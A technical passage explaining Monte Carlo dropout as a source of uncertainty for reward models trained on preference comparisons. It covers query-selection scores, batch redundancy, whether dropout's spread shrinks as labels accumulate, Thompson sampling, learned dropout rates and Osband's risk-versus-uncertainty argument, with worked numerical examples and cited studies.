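Each sampled reward function counts as one vote for the item with the higher total. If $q$ is the share of votes for A, the variance of a vote is $q(1-q)$. This variance is 0 when the vote is unanimous and highest, at 0.25, when the vote splits evenly. In the example, five masks give A the higher total, two give B the higher total and one gives a tie. Counting the tie as half a vote makes $q = 5.5/8$, about 0.69, and the vote variance about 0.21.

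This belongs to an older family of methods. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) traces disagreement-based selection to work such as query-by-committee, which Seung and colleagues published in 1992. In query-by-committee, several models label each example, and the algorithm asks a person about the ones on which the models disagree most. According to the survey, a dropout network can replace a separately trained committee.

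Disagreement queries in deep preference learning go back to the ensemble rule of Christiano and colleagues. If each of their three models casts a simple vote, the only possible scores are 0 when they agree and 2/9 when they split two to one. The rule can then identify contested pairs but cannot rank them.

To test the rule, they replaced it with uniformly random queries and left the rest of the system unchanged. They ran each robotics task five times with 700 simulated labels and each Atari game three times with 5,500. They called the rule crude, reported that it hurt performance in some tasks, and wrote that queries should ideally depend on the expected value of the information they provide. Shin and colleagues later applied the same vote variance to dropout samples.

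With last-layer dropout, one can work out roughly which pairs this rule selects. When many features contribute and none dominates, the reward difference is approximately Gaussian, so

$$q \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_k (a_k-b_k)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{p}{1-p}\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Even with only three features, this gives 0.70 in the example, close to the exact 0.69. The vote is most evenly split when large contributions in opposite directions nearly cancel. Disagreement queries therefore ask the teacher about trade-offs, such as whether a faster run is worth a less stable gait.

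For fixed weights, changing the dropout rate at prediction time multiplies this ratio by the same factor for every pair, so it changes the vote shares but leaves the ranking of pairs almost unchanged. In the example, lowering the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 raises A's exact share of the vote to 0.91 and reduces the vote variance to 0.08.

### Information gain and predictive entropy

Votes ignore the margin. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 8, although the Bradley–Terry model treats the smaller lead as almost a coin flip. Information gain takes the margin into account. Let $p_m = \sigma(R_{z_m}(A) - R_{z_m}(B))$ be the predicted probability under mask $m$, let $\bar p$ be the average over $M$ masks, and let $H(u) = -u\ln u - (1-u)\ln(1-u)$ be the entropy of a two-way choice. The estimate is

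$$\widehat{I} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

This is the sampled version of the mutual information introduced earlier. The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. In the example, the average probability is 0.67, which has an entropy of 0.63 nats. The eight predictions have an average entropy of 0.25 nats, so the information gain is 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits.

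Plain predictive entropy uses only the first term, $H(\bar p)$, so it counts aleatoric uncertainty as well as epistemic. The table below compares the scores on three pairs, all with a dropout rate of 0.5. In the near-identical pair, the differences are those in the worked example divided by 100. In the pair with a clear winner, all three features favour A by 5.

| Pair | Differences between contributions | Variance of reward difference | Vote variance | Predictive entropy (nats) | Information gain (nats) |
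|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 3, −2, 1 | 14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Near-identical items | 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.0002 |
| Clear winner | 5, 5, 5 | 75 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Predictive entropy ranks the near-identical pair first, although the answer would be close to pure noise. Vote variance scores that pair the same as the worked example, because shrinking every difference by the same factor leaves the votes unchanged. The variance of the reward difference puts the clear winner first, even though no mask gives B the higher total. Only information gain ranks the worked example first and the near-identical pair last. The clear winner's gain of 0.15 is an artefact of having so few features. Almost all of it comes from the one mask in eight that switches everything off, which would practically never occur with 64 features.

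Another option is the variance of the predicted probability, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) computes from a Laplace approximation. This variance is 0.14 for the worked example and about 0.0001 for the near-identical pair, so it also depends on the margin. The method has a setting that shifts between choosing pairs with high variance and comparing responses that already score highly. Comparing high-scoring responses suits someone who mainly wants to find the best response and doesn't need an accurate reward everywhere.

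Information gain has some experimental support. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared it with disagreement and predictive entropy using five ways of approximating the posterior, including dropout. Information gain was the only score that did at least as well as random query selection with all five. The labels came from a simulated teacher that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which favours a score derived from that model. A good score can't compensate for poor samples, and in experiments by Shin and colleagues, queries chosen using dropout often did worse than random ones.

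### The selection loop

The complete procedure, often called pool-based active learning, runs as follows.

1. Collect segments or responses and form a pool of unlabelled pairs.
2. Pick some pairs at random and ask the teacher to label them.
3. Train the reward model with dropout, using one shared mask for both items in each comparison.
4. Draw $M$ new masks and compute every item's total reward under each mask.
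5. Score the candidate pairs and send the highest-scoring pair, or a batch of them, to the teacher.
6. Add the new labels, retrain, and return to step 4 until the labelling budget runs out.

Using the same masks for the whole pool greatly reduces the computation in step 4. A pool of 1,000 segments contains 499,500 possible pairs, but 30 masks require only 30,000 totals, and each pair's difference under each mask is then a single subtraction. Shin and colleagues point out that the search can also stop at any time and return the best pair found so far.

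The random labels in step 2 are necessary because an untrained network's disagreements reflect its random starting weights. Shin and colleagues began with five random comparisons in simple mazes and added one query per round. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose state is described by 17 numbers, they began with 50 and added ten per round. They also tried other starting numbers for HalfCheetah, using an ensemble to choose the later queries. Selecting by disagreement scored 41.6 and random selection scored 34.2 when they started from 50 comparisons, but the advantage was smaller from 25 or 100. They suggest that 25 comparisons were too few to give useful disagreements, while 100 were enough to train a good reward model without further selection. The best starting number therefore depends on the task, and a fair test of active selection has to avoid starting with too few or too many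 comparisons.

Retraining can account for much of the running time. Zhou and Biyik retrained their dropout model on all the labels after every query, because training on the newest label alone would make the network forget earlier ones. Shin and colleagues instead continued from the existing weights and made one more pass through the enlarged dataset. This takes less computation, but the network trains on early labels more times than on later ones. Shin and colleagues trained the policy only after reward learning had finished.

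If the policy trains alongside the reward model, the pool in step 1 has to keep changing. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their robotics comparisons from an untrained policy, then asked for labels less often as the policy improved. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it played extremely long rallies. No selection rule could have prevented this, because the agent later learned behaviour that was not in the initial pool.

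Brown and colleagues used Bayesian REX's MCMC samples to show how much adding well-chosen runs can help. In Breakout, an idle policy that never released the ball had an average predicted return of 41.2, while four partly trained policies that played had averages between 1.5 and 13.9. They added one run of the idle policy, ranked below the original demonstrations, and one run of a successful policy, ranked above them. The idle policy's predicted return then fell to −5.0. They chose these runs by hand, but a selection loop could find similar ones if it regularly added the current policy's behaviour to the pool.

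### Noise from too few masks

Last-layer dropout gives the mean and variance of a reward difference exactly, but vote shares and information gain usually have to be estimated from a limited number of random masks. If the true vote share is 0.7, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 with five masks, 0.08 with 30 and 0.05 with 100.

Choosing the highest score from a large pool makes this noise more harmful, because it tends to select pairs whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose 90 per cent of all possible masks give A the higher total. With five masks, there is still an 8 per cent chance of a three-to-two split either way, which is the highest possible disagreement. In a pool of 10,000 such pairs, about 800 would tie for the highest score. With 30 masks, the chance of a split at least that even is less than 1 in 50,000.

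Another problem is that the estimate of information gain is too low on average, because the entropy of an average over few samples tends to underestimate the true value. With a single mask, the two terms are equal, so the estimate is always zero. For the worked example, the average shortfall is about 0.07 nats with five masks and 0.003 with 100. The shortfall is larger for pairs on which the masks disagree more, so a small sample makes the best queries harder to identify.

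Shin and colleagues tested 15, 30 and 60 dropout samples on the Hopper task. The final policies scored 1,034, 1,054 and 1,062 with disagreement queries, and 1,064, 1,117 and 1,087 with information gain. With only three random seeds per setting, these differences are too small to identify the best number, but they give little reason to go far beyond 30. Zhou and Biyik used 100. When dropout acts only on the last layer, extra masks add so little computation that there is no reason to limit their number.

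If the whole pool shares the same masks and few of them happen to remove an important feature, every pair that depends on that feature gets a misleadingly low score. Drawing new masks each round keeps one unlucky set from affecting the whole run.

### Redundancy within a batch

Asking one question at a time means retraining after every answer, so in practice teachers often label a batch. Choosing the ten highest-scoring pairs of clips is a poor way to fill it, because shifting a pair by a single frame barely changes its score, so the batch may contain ten versions of one question.

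In the worked example, one answer provides 0.38 nats of information about the reward function. Two independent answers to the same question would provide 0.77 nats if the second added as much as the first, but they provide only 0.55. The second answer adds just 0.16 nats, because all it does is help average out the noise in the teacher's answers. A different question with a gain of 0.2 nats would be a better choice if the information from its answer did not overlap with that from the first.

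In principle, one can calculate the information gain of a whole batch from the same dropout samples by finding the probability of each combination of answers under every mask. Ten comparisons have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the number of possible batches is far larger, so most methods use a shortcut. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) scores pairs by epistemic uncertainty, then uses clustering to keep the selected queries different from one another. It also favours pairs relevant to the current policy. In locomotion and robotic manipulation tasks, the combination could outperform earlier methods with the same number of queries, though this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the clustering.

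Smaller batches also reduce redundancy. In the HalfCheetah experiments by Shin and colleagues, ensemble disagreement scored 31.1 with 5 queries per round, 41.6 with 10 and 32.5 with 20. Batches of 20 did worse than batches of 10 despite providing more labels. Redundancy may be part of the reason, but the researchers think the likely explanation is that they had tuned the amount of training for 10 queries per round.

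## Does dropout uncertainty shrink as comparisons accumulate?

Asking the teacher more questions makes sense only if the answers reduce the model's uncertainty. With an exact posterior, they do on average. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that the expected mutual information between a label and the weights cannot rise as independently drawn examples are added. Dropout with a fixed rate has no such guarantee, and in one simple case its spread cannot narrow.

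### Why duplicated data change nothing

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered a network with a fixed dropout rate between 0 and 1, trained on a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples to minimise

$$J_D(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(x_i,y_i \mid \theta,z) + R(\theta)\big].$$

Here $z$ is the dropout mask, $L$ is any loss and $R$ is any penalty on the weights. According to their Lemma 1, duplicating the dataset leaves the distribution of the trained network's outputs unchanged.

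The proof is short. Copy the dataset $k$ times, so that the sum has $kn$ terms and each example appears $k$ times. Then

$$J_{kD}(\theta) = \frac{1}{kn}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[L(x_i,y_i \mid \theta,z) + R(\theta)\big] = J_D(\theta)$$

for every $\theta$, so both datasets have the same best weights. The masks also come from the same distribution, because the rate is fixed. The outputs depend only on the weights and the mask, so their distribution is the same too.

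The lemma concerns the best weights, not the weights a particular training run finds. Doubling the dataset doubles the gradient steps per epoch, which can matter if training stops early. Copying a file adds no evidence, but the same data could also arise if the teacher answered every question again, independently, and gave the same answers in the same proportions. An exact posterior would then narrow, while the dropout distribution would not. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived" but use it to make the general point that the dropout rate doesn't depend on the data.

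The proof also assumes that the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the average loss, but the variational argument requires a weight decay that falls as $1/n$. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) adds one fixed penalty to the sum of the losses, which is equivalent to a $1/n$ penalty on the average loss. Duplicating the data then halves the relative weight of the penalty, so the lemma no longer applies.

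However, this does not shrink the spread to zero. As copies are added, the penalty fades and the weights approach those that training would find without it. Those weights usually still give different outputs under different masks. The spread may even grow, because the penalty had been keeping the weights small.

### One feature and one contested pair

Take a reward model with a single feature, a dropout rate of 0.5 and no weight decay. The teacher compares the same pair $n$ times and prefers A in 70 per cent of the answers. When the mask switches the feature off, A's lead is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$ whatever the weight. Training can therefore only adjust the lead $u$ that A has when the feature is on. The best value satisfies $\sigma(u) = 0.7$, so

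$$u = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

The dropout samples are 0 and 0.85, equally often, so their standard deviation is 0.42. This calculation does not use the number of labels.

With a flat prior on A's lead, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{0.21\,n}$, because each label contributes $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ units of information. This formula gives 0.69 after 10 labels, slightly below the true figure of 0.74, and 0.069 after 1,000. Dropout and the exact posterior have the same standard deviation at about 27 labels. Dropout is overconfident with fewer labels and underconfident with more.

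More labels don't correct dropout's average prediction either. Half the masks give A a 50 per cent chance and half give it 70, so the average stays at 60. If the teacher's answers had split evenly, the best weight would be zero and every mask would give A a 50 per cent chance. Dropout would then show no uncertainty, even after only two labels.

Adding weight decay with the correct $1/n$ scaling makes the trend worse. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on the weight, the exact posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.56 at 10 labels to 0.069 at 1,000. The dropout standard deviation rises from 0.29 to 0.42, because the prior shrinks the weight less as labels accumulate.

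The crossover at 27 labels is specific to this network. If 64 identical features shared the work, their random omissions would partly cancel, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.11, and the crossover would move to roughly 400 labels. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derive the general pattern for a linear network that estimates the average $\bar y$ of a set of numbers. It has $K$ units, which share the same weight after training, and its dropout variance is

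$$\frac{K\,p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}.$$

The variance depends on the dropout rate, the number of units and the size of the estimate, but not on the number of observations, $n$. One test used 500 units, a dropout rate of 0.2 and 3,200 numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1. The formula predicts a variance of 0.050, and the measured variance was 0.058. With a known noise level and a flat prior, the exact posterior variance of the mean would be 1/3,200, or about 0.0003.

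Verdoja and Kyrki also found that a network's spread can disappear completely. They trained a small nonlinear network on 32,000 noisy readings of a constant. When the last layer had a bias term, which dropout never removes, training reduced the weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias. A reward model can't fit a preference this way, because the bias adds the same amount to both items' rewards and cancels when they are compared.

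### New and varied comparisons

Unlike duplicates, new comparisons usually involve new items, which change the trained weights and therefore the spread of predicted rewards across dropout masks. The network also has to rank more pairs the same way under different masks, and some of that agreement may carry over to other pairs.

Fellaji and colleagues tested whether uncertainty shrinks with more data in image classifiers with a fixed dropout rate of 0.3. They used nested training sets, ranging from 0.5 per cent of the available data to all of it, and checked whether the average mutual information on test images fell at each step up in size. It fell in 100 per cent of steps on MNIST (handwritten digits), 92 per cent on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 77 per cent on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). For ensembles of ten networks, the figures were 100, 88 and 42 per cent, so dropout did as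 well or better on this test. Uncertainty from fixed-rate dropout can therefore shrink as varied data accumulate.

But mutual information can fall without the scores becoming more similar across masks. If half the masks give A a lead of 5 and the other half a lead of 15, they all predict that A will almost certainly win. The mutual information is then about 0.002 nats, although the leads have a standard deviation of 5. More training data can produce this pattern by making the scores larger. Similar predictions about the winner may be good enough for choosing queries, but not for a penalty based on the reward's variance.

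Other experiments found less narrowing. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024), which used a dropout rate of 0.5, mutual information fell steadily with more data on MNIST but rose over part of the range on CIFAR-10. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) trained a ResNet-32 image classifier on 20, 50 or 100 per cent of its data and found that the predictions of four dropout samples differed by the same amount each time. In *B-BACN* (2023), a study of networks that locate cracks in photographs, dropout's epistemic variance did not fall consistently towards zero with more data. The expected decline appeared more clearly on toy datasets.

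Fellaji and colleagues also found that larger networks had less epistemic uncertainty in nearly every comparison, although a more flexible model should have more. One reason may be that random omissions average out over more units, as in the linear formula. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary ensembles showed much the same pattern.

Uncertainty should also shrink mainly near the data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted a curve to 15, 50 and 150 points, leaving a gap in the middle of the input range. For a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with sampled weights, uncertainty shrank near the data but stayed high in the gap. For a network with a dropout rate of 0.15, the spread was nearly the same everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout network trained on 10,000 points around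 an empty circle made large errors inside it, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere. Combining several dropout networks from different random starts gave a more sensible uncertainty profile, but this requires training an ensemble instead of a single network.

These were regression and image tasks, not preference tasks. Reward models probably share the problem because dropout masks produce a spread in their predictions the same way, but comparisons also limit which reward differences the network can learn.

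### Repeated queries and stopping rules

A spread that is too wide by the same factor for every pair barely changes the ranking of queries. The ranking becomes unreliable when some pairs have far more data than others. Suppose two pairs depend on separate features and the teacher prefers A in 70 per cent of the answers for both, but the first pair has 1,000 labels and the second has 10. In the one-feature model, the exact information gain from one more answer is about 0.0005 nats for the first pair and 0.047 for the second, while the dropout estimate is 0.021 for both.

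A selection loop using dropout would therefore give the pair with 1,000 answers the same priority as the pair with 10. Removing answered pairs from the pool prevents exact repeats but not near-copies. Counting how many similar pairs the teacher has already labelled would help, but that count would have to be kept separately from the dropout model.

A stopping rule with a fixed information-gain threshold can stop too early or never stop. Suppose the loop stops asking about a pair when its information gain falls below 0.01 nats. With the exact posterior, this happens after about 50 labels. With dropout it never happens, because the estimate stays at 0.021. With a threshold of 0.03, dropout stops after 10 labels, when the true gain is still 0.047. No threshold works for dropout in this example, because its estimate doesn't change as labels arrive. Stopping when predictions change little between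 rounds avoids this problem, although slow or badly chosen queries could make the predictions look stable too early.

Fellaji and colleagues describe a related problem for systems that decide one at a time whether to pay an expert to label each example. The system discards an example because its epistemic uncertainty is below the threshold, but after training on other data, the uncertainty for that example rises above the threshold. Under an exact posterior, uncertainty can rise for an individual example, but not on average over new data. With dropout, even the test-set average sometimes rose as the training set grew.

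### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by drawing one reward function from the posterior and acting as if it were correct. At first the draws differ, so the agent tries different actions. As the posterior concentrates, the draws become similar and the agent settles on the best action. With dropout, each draw uses a new mask. If different masks keep producing different reward functions however many comparisons accumulate, the agent never stops exploring.

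Osband and colleagues prove this for a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays out with probability $1/2$ and the other with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. Suppose $K$ units estimate the better machine's value. With probability $p^K$, the dropout mask removes all of them, and the agent then has at least an even chance of choosing the worse machine. Because $p^K$ stays the same however much data the agent collects, the expected loss after $T$ rounds is at least $\varepsilon p^K T/2$. The loss therefore grows in proportion to $T$, whereas under Thompson sampling with a reasonable posterior it grows roughly with $\log T$.

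For $K = 64$ and a rate of 0.5, $p^K$ is about $5\times10^{-20}$, so this bound alone gives no reason to worry. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that it is very conservative. The linear variance formula gives a more realistic figure. If the machines pay out 60 and 50 per cent of the time and each has its own 64 units, the two estimates have standard deviations of about 0.075 and 0.063, and a random mask ranks the worse machine higher about 15 per cent of the time. That share does not fall with more plays, whereas after 1,000 plays of each machine, draws from the exact posterior would make the same mistake less than once in 100,000 times.

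The same thing happens with preferences. In the one-feature example, half the sampled reward functions give A and B the same reward. An agent that breaks ties at random therefore chooses B a quarter of the time, even after 1,000 labels that favour A. With the exact posterior, the probability of drawing a function that gives B the higher reward is 9 per cent after 10 labels and practically zero after 1,000.

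Osband and colleagues also tried dropout in a set of chain environments, where the number of episodes random exploration needs doubles with every extra step. They tuned the dropout rate and how often to draw a new mask, but the dropout agent still failed to learn the longer chains. This result is weaker evidence about reward models than the slot-machine calculation, because dropout here sampled estimates of long-run value, not reward functions, and uncertainty about value has additional problems.

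Thompson sampling requires accurate predictions of several outcomes together, as well as of each one separately. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* illustrates this with a set of actions, all but one of which are known to produce a reward half the time. The remaining action produces a reward either always or never, with equal probability. Every action has a 50 per cent chance of producing a reward on the next try, but only the last one is worth testing. To recognise this, an agent has to predict that two tries of the last action will give the same result, while two tries of any other action may differ.

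In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) measured the error of such joint predictions on artificial classification problems, after tuning each method's settings. For ten predictions at once, dropout had an error of 1.35, compared with 1.37 for a single ordinary network and 1.02 for an ensemble whose members each included a random, untrained "prior" network. The three had almost the same error on single predictions. Performance in a separate decision task correlated strongly with the joint errors but not significantly with the single-prediction errors. Tuning the dropout rate once for the whole benchmark therefore didn't give dropout a useful advantage over a single network.

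### Letting the data set the dropout rate

Critics and supporters of the Bayesian interpretation of dropout agree that the rate should depend on the data. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) quotes Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced deep ensembles, as arguing that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, so dropout with an untuned rate is better understood as a kind of ensemble. Gal and colleagues, who support the Bayesian interpretation, called the fixed-rate behaviour a degeneracy and wrote that the rate has to fall to zero as data accumulate without limit.

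One could search over rates on held-out data, but an active-learning loop would have to repeat the search every time new labels arrived. Concrete Dropout instead learns a rate $p_j$ for each layer while it trains the weights. For comparisons, its objective is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(\Delta_i\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j\left[\frac{(1-p_j)\,\ell^2}{2}\lVert M_j\rVert^2 - K_j H(p_j)\right],$$

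where $\Delta_i$ is the preferred item's lead under the mask for comparison $i$, $K_j$ is the number of units the mask can remove in layer $j$, and $H$ is the entropy of a two-way choice. When training can change the rate, the entropy term pulls it towards 0.5, where the entropy is highest. The likelihood usually favours a lower rate, because random omissions make the predictions worse. Since the entropy term carries a factor of $1/n$, the likelihood gains influence as comparisons accumulate.

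Gradient descent can't adjust $p_j$ directly, because a unit is either on or off and a tiny change in the rate usually changes nothing. Concrete Dropout replaces the switch with a smooth one. It draws a number $v$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde d = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\ln\frac{v}{1-v}\right]\right),$$

then multiplies the unit's output by $1-\tilde d$. At a low temperature $t$, $\tilde d$ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it is close to 1 with a probability of about $p$. With $p = 0.2$ and the published code's temperature of 0.1, drawing $v = 0.9$ gives $\tilde d = 0.9997$, which in effect switches the unit off. For any fixed $v$, $\tilde d$ changes smoothly with $p$, so ordinary backpropagation can train the rate.

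In the one-feature example with no weight decay, the best dropout rate is exactly $p = 1/(1+e^{0.082n})$, where 0.082 is the average reduction in loss per label from having the feature on.

| Labels | Exact posterior's standard deviation | Dropout's, fixed rate of 0.5 | Learned rate | Dropout's, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
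| 100 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.42 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The learned dropout rate makes the distribution concentrate, but much too fast. This rate equals the posterior probability that the feature is irrelevant, assuming even prior odds and taking the trained weight as given. A hundred labels are enough to rule out irrelevance but leave considerable doubt about the weight's size. Dropout cannot represent that doubt because each sample sets the weight to either zero or its trained value.

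Wide networks behave differently, because each unit matters less and the entropy term adds up over many of them. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on noisy points from a straight line. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic standard deviation fell, and the learned dropout rates went from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4, still far from zero. In an ordinary straight-line fit, a thousandfold increase in data would narrow the posterior by a factor of about 32, so a decrease alone doesn't show that the uncertainty shrinks by the right amount.

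On MNIST, the dropout rates in the first two layers of a smaller network fell to zero as the training set grew, while those in the later layers changed relatively little. Outside the first layer, the rates rose with the number of hidden units, as one would expect if larger models leave more to learn. Fellaji and colleagues saw the opposite trend in fixed-rate networks, where uncertainty fell as the models grew.

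Gal and colleagues also used Concrete Dropout in a network that predicted the motion of a pendulum on a cart, for an agent learning to balance the pendulum. The learned dropout rates and the epistemic uncertainty both fell as the agent completed more episodes. But the agent's total reward only matched that of an earlier version with a fixed rate of 0.1, so the shrinking uncertainty brought no visible benefit on this task. On nine standard regression datasets, learned rates had an average rank of 2.44 for held-out log-likelihood, against 2.56 for hand-tuned dropout, a difference well within the reported error.

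The published code leaves the $1/n$ factor to the user. For a cross-entropy loss, the weight on the entropy term should be 1 divided by the number of comparisons, so the default of 0.00001 is right for 100,000 comparisons. With only 50, the default makes the term 2,000 times too weak, and the dropout rates fall too soon. If the user keeps both penalty weights constant as the dataset grows, the conditions of Lemma 1 hold again, and duplicating the comparisons leaves the whole objective unchanged, including the part that sets the dropout rate. In a selection loop, the user has to update both weights every time the teacher adds labels.

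Even with the correct scaling, Concrete Dropout learns only one dropout rate per layer. If many comparisons test one feature of the last layer and none test another, both still get the same rate. Lowering that rate reduces the apparent uncertainty about both features, even though queries about the untested one would be the most useful. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer object more generally that Concrete Dropout improves the variational approximation in the limit but doesn't guarantee how quickly it improves or how close it gets to exact Bayesian inference.

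In *Rate-In*, Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) adjust the dropout rate for each layer and each input after training, without using labels. They estimate how much information about a layer's input the dropout noise destroys, then raise or lower the rate until this information loss is close to a chosen threshold. They report better calibration on medical images. But the threshold doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so nothing in the method makes the uncertainty shrink as the dataset grows.

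No later work appears to have tested whether learning the dropout rate restores concentration as the dataset grows, and no published reward model appears to use a learned rate. Shin and colleagues, for example, applied ordinary dropout to the last layer of their preference model. A direct test with simulated teachers would take few resources. Researchers could train fixed-rate and learned-rate reward models on growing sets of comparisons and check the models' spread against long MCMC runs over the last layer's weights.

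## Does dropout uncertainty measure ignorance or noise?

A spread that stays the same however many comparisons arrive looks more like the randomness of a coin flip than like ignorance, because more data doesn't reduce it. Ian Osband drew this conclusion in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning: Bayes, Bootstrap and the Dangers of Dropout*, arguing that dropout approximates risk, not uncertainty. If he is right, a selection loop that uses dropout will keep sending pairs with near-random answers to the teacher, and a penalty on reward variance will lower the scores of noisy responses instead of unfamiliar ones.

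### Osband's argument

Osband uses "risk" to mean the randomness in an outcome that remains even for someone who knows the model's parameters exactly, and "uncertainty" to mean confusion over which parameters are right. Someone who knows that a coin is fair faces risk on every flip but no uncertainty, while someone with an untested coin faces both. These are usually called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. In preference learning, risk is the inconsistency of the teacher's answers to a single query.

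The argument has five steps:

1. Good decisions from data require Bayesian inference or something close to it.
2. A Bayesian posterior represents uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. Risk does not shrink.
3. An agent choosing what to explore needs to know its uncertainty, because repeating a gamble teaches it little once it knows the odds.
4. The randomness in Monte Carlo dropout comes from a dropout rate and a network size that the user picks in advance, so more data need not reduce it.
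5. Dropout therefore approximates the risk in a fixed model, not uncertainty about which model is right.

Osband and colleagues restated the first step in 2018, citing the result that only Bayesian decision rules are admissible. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some. This result applies to exact Bayesian rules and doesn't show which of two approximations is better, so it can't count against dropout without further evidence.

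The second and third steps are sound, and the same 2018 paper illustrates them with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. As the flips accumulate, beliefs about the probability of heads narrow around 0.5, but the outcomes stay split between 0 (tails) and 1 (heads). Starting from a uniform prior, the standard deviation of the belief falls from 0.14 after five heads and five tails to 0.016 after 500 of each, while the standard deviation of a single flip stays at 0.5.

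The fourth step holds for a fixed dropout rate, as the duplication lemma and the one-feature model showed, but the fifth doesn't follow from it. A spread that doesn't shrink with more data isn't necessarily a measure of noise, because other quantities, such as the number of units in the network, don't shrink with more data either. To show that dropout measures noise, one would have to show that its spread grows as the teacher's answers become less consistent and shrinks as they become more consistent.

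Dropout uncertainty does not seem to measure noise in a linear network that estimates an average, because Verdoja and Kyrki's formula for it does not include the noise level. For a given average, ten times more noise in the data leaves the standard deviation of the predictions unchanged, while doubling the average doubles it.

### Even splits, lopsided splits and no labels

Preference labels allow a cleaner test, because the amounts of data and noise can vary separately. The table uses the one-feature reward model with a dropout rate of 0.5. The noise column gives the entropy of a single answer, based on the observed split of answers.

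| Labels for the pair | Noise in one answer (nats) | Exact standard deviation of A's lead | Dropout's standard deviation | Exact information gain (nats) | Dropout's information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, split 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 100, split 95/5 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.47 | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| None | Unknown | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |

The first two rows use a flat prior and no weight decay. The last row needs a prior of finite width, here with a standard deviation of 1, and any amount of weight decay.

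An even split makes the best weight zero, as before, so dropout shows no spread for the noisiest possible pair. When 95 of the 100 labels favour A, the best lead with the feature on is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94, so the samples are 0 and 2.94 and their standard deviation is 1.47. The spread has grown even though the labels are much more consistent, which is the opposite of what Osband's conclusion predicts.

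Dropout ranks these two pairs correctly by standard deviation, but for the wrong reason. The exact posterior is wider for the lopsided pair because a teacher who almost always picks the same option reveals little about the size of its lead. Dropout's spread is wider for that pair because the lead is larger. One more answer would provide 0.005 nats of information about either pair, but dropout estimates 0.14 nats for the lopsided pair and zero for the other.

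Dropout fails most seriously as a measure of ignorance on the unlabelled pair. As with the earlier feature for a response's language, the exact posterior stays as wide as the prior, but weight decay shrinks the weight to zero, so dropout's spread disappears. A loop that selects pairs by information gain would rank this one last when it should rank it first. Removing weight decay doesn't help much, because the weight then stays at its random starting value and the spread depends on that value.

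### A near-tie that never settles

With several features, dropout can also show a large spread for a pair that the teacher has judged many times. Suppose three features contribute 3, −2 and −1 to the reward difference between A and B, so the full network gives the two items equal rewards. Other comparisons, which test the features separately, constrain the weights.

At a rate of 0.5, the eight masks give A leads of 0, 6, −4, −2, 2, 4, −6 and 0. A leads in three, B leads in three and two are ties, so the vote variance is 0.25, the highest possible. The standard deviation of the lead is about 3.7, and the estimated information gain is 0.40 nats. None of these figures changes if the teacher labels the pair 1,000 times and the answers split evenly. The exact posterior for the lead would then have a standard deviation of at most 0.063, and another answer would add at most about 0.0005 nats of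 information.

The assumption about the weights matters because training on the near-tie penalises masks that predict a confident winner. Without other comparisons, this penalty would shrink all three contributions towards zero, as in the one-feature model. Shrinking them by the same factor would reduce the variance but leave the votes evenly split.

This pair's labels are as noisy as those of the evenly split pair in the table, but dropout's standard deviation is 3.7 for this pair and 0 for the other. If the signs change so that the contributions differ by 3, 2 and 1, A leads by 6 and the teacher chooses it more than 99 per cent of the time. The noise in an answer falls from 0.69 nats to 0.02, but the variance of the lead stays at 14 because the formula squares each difference.

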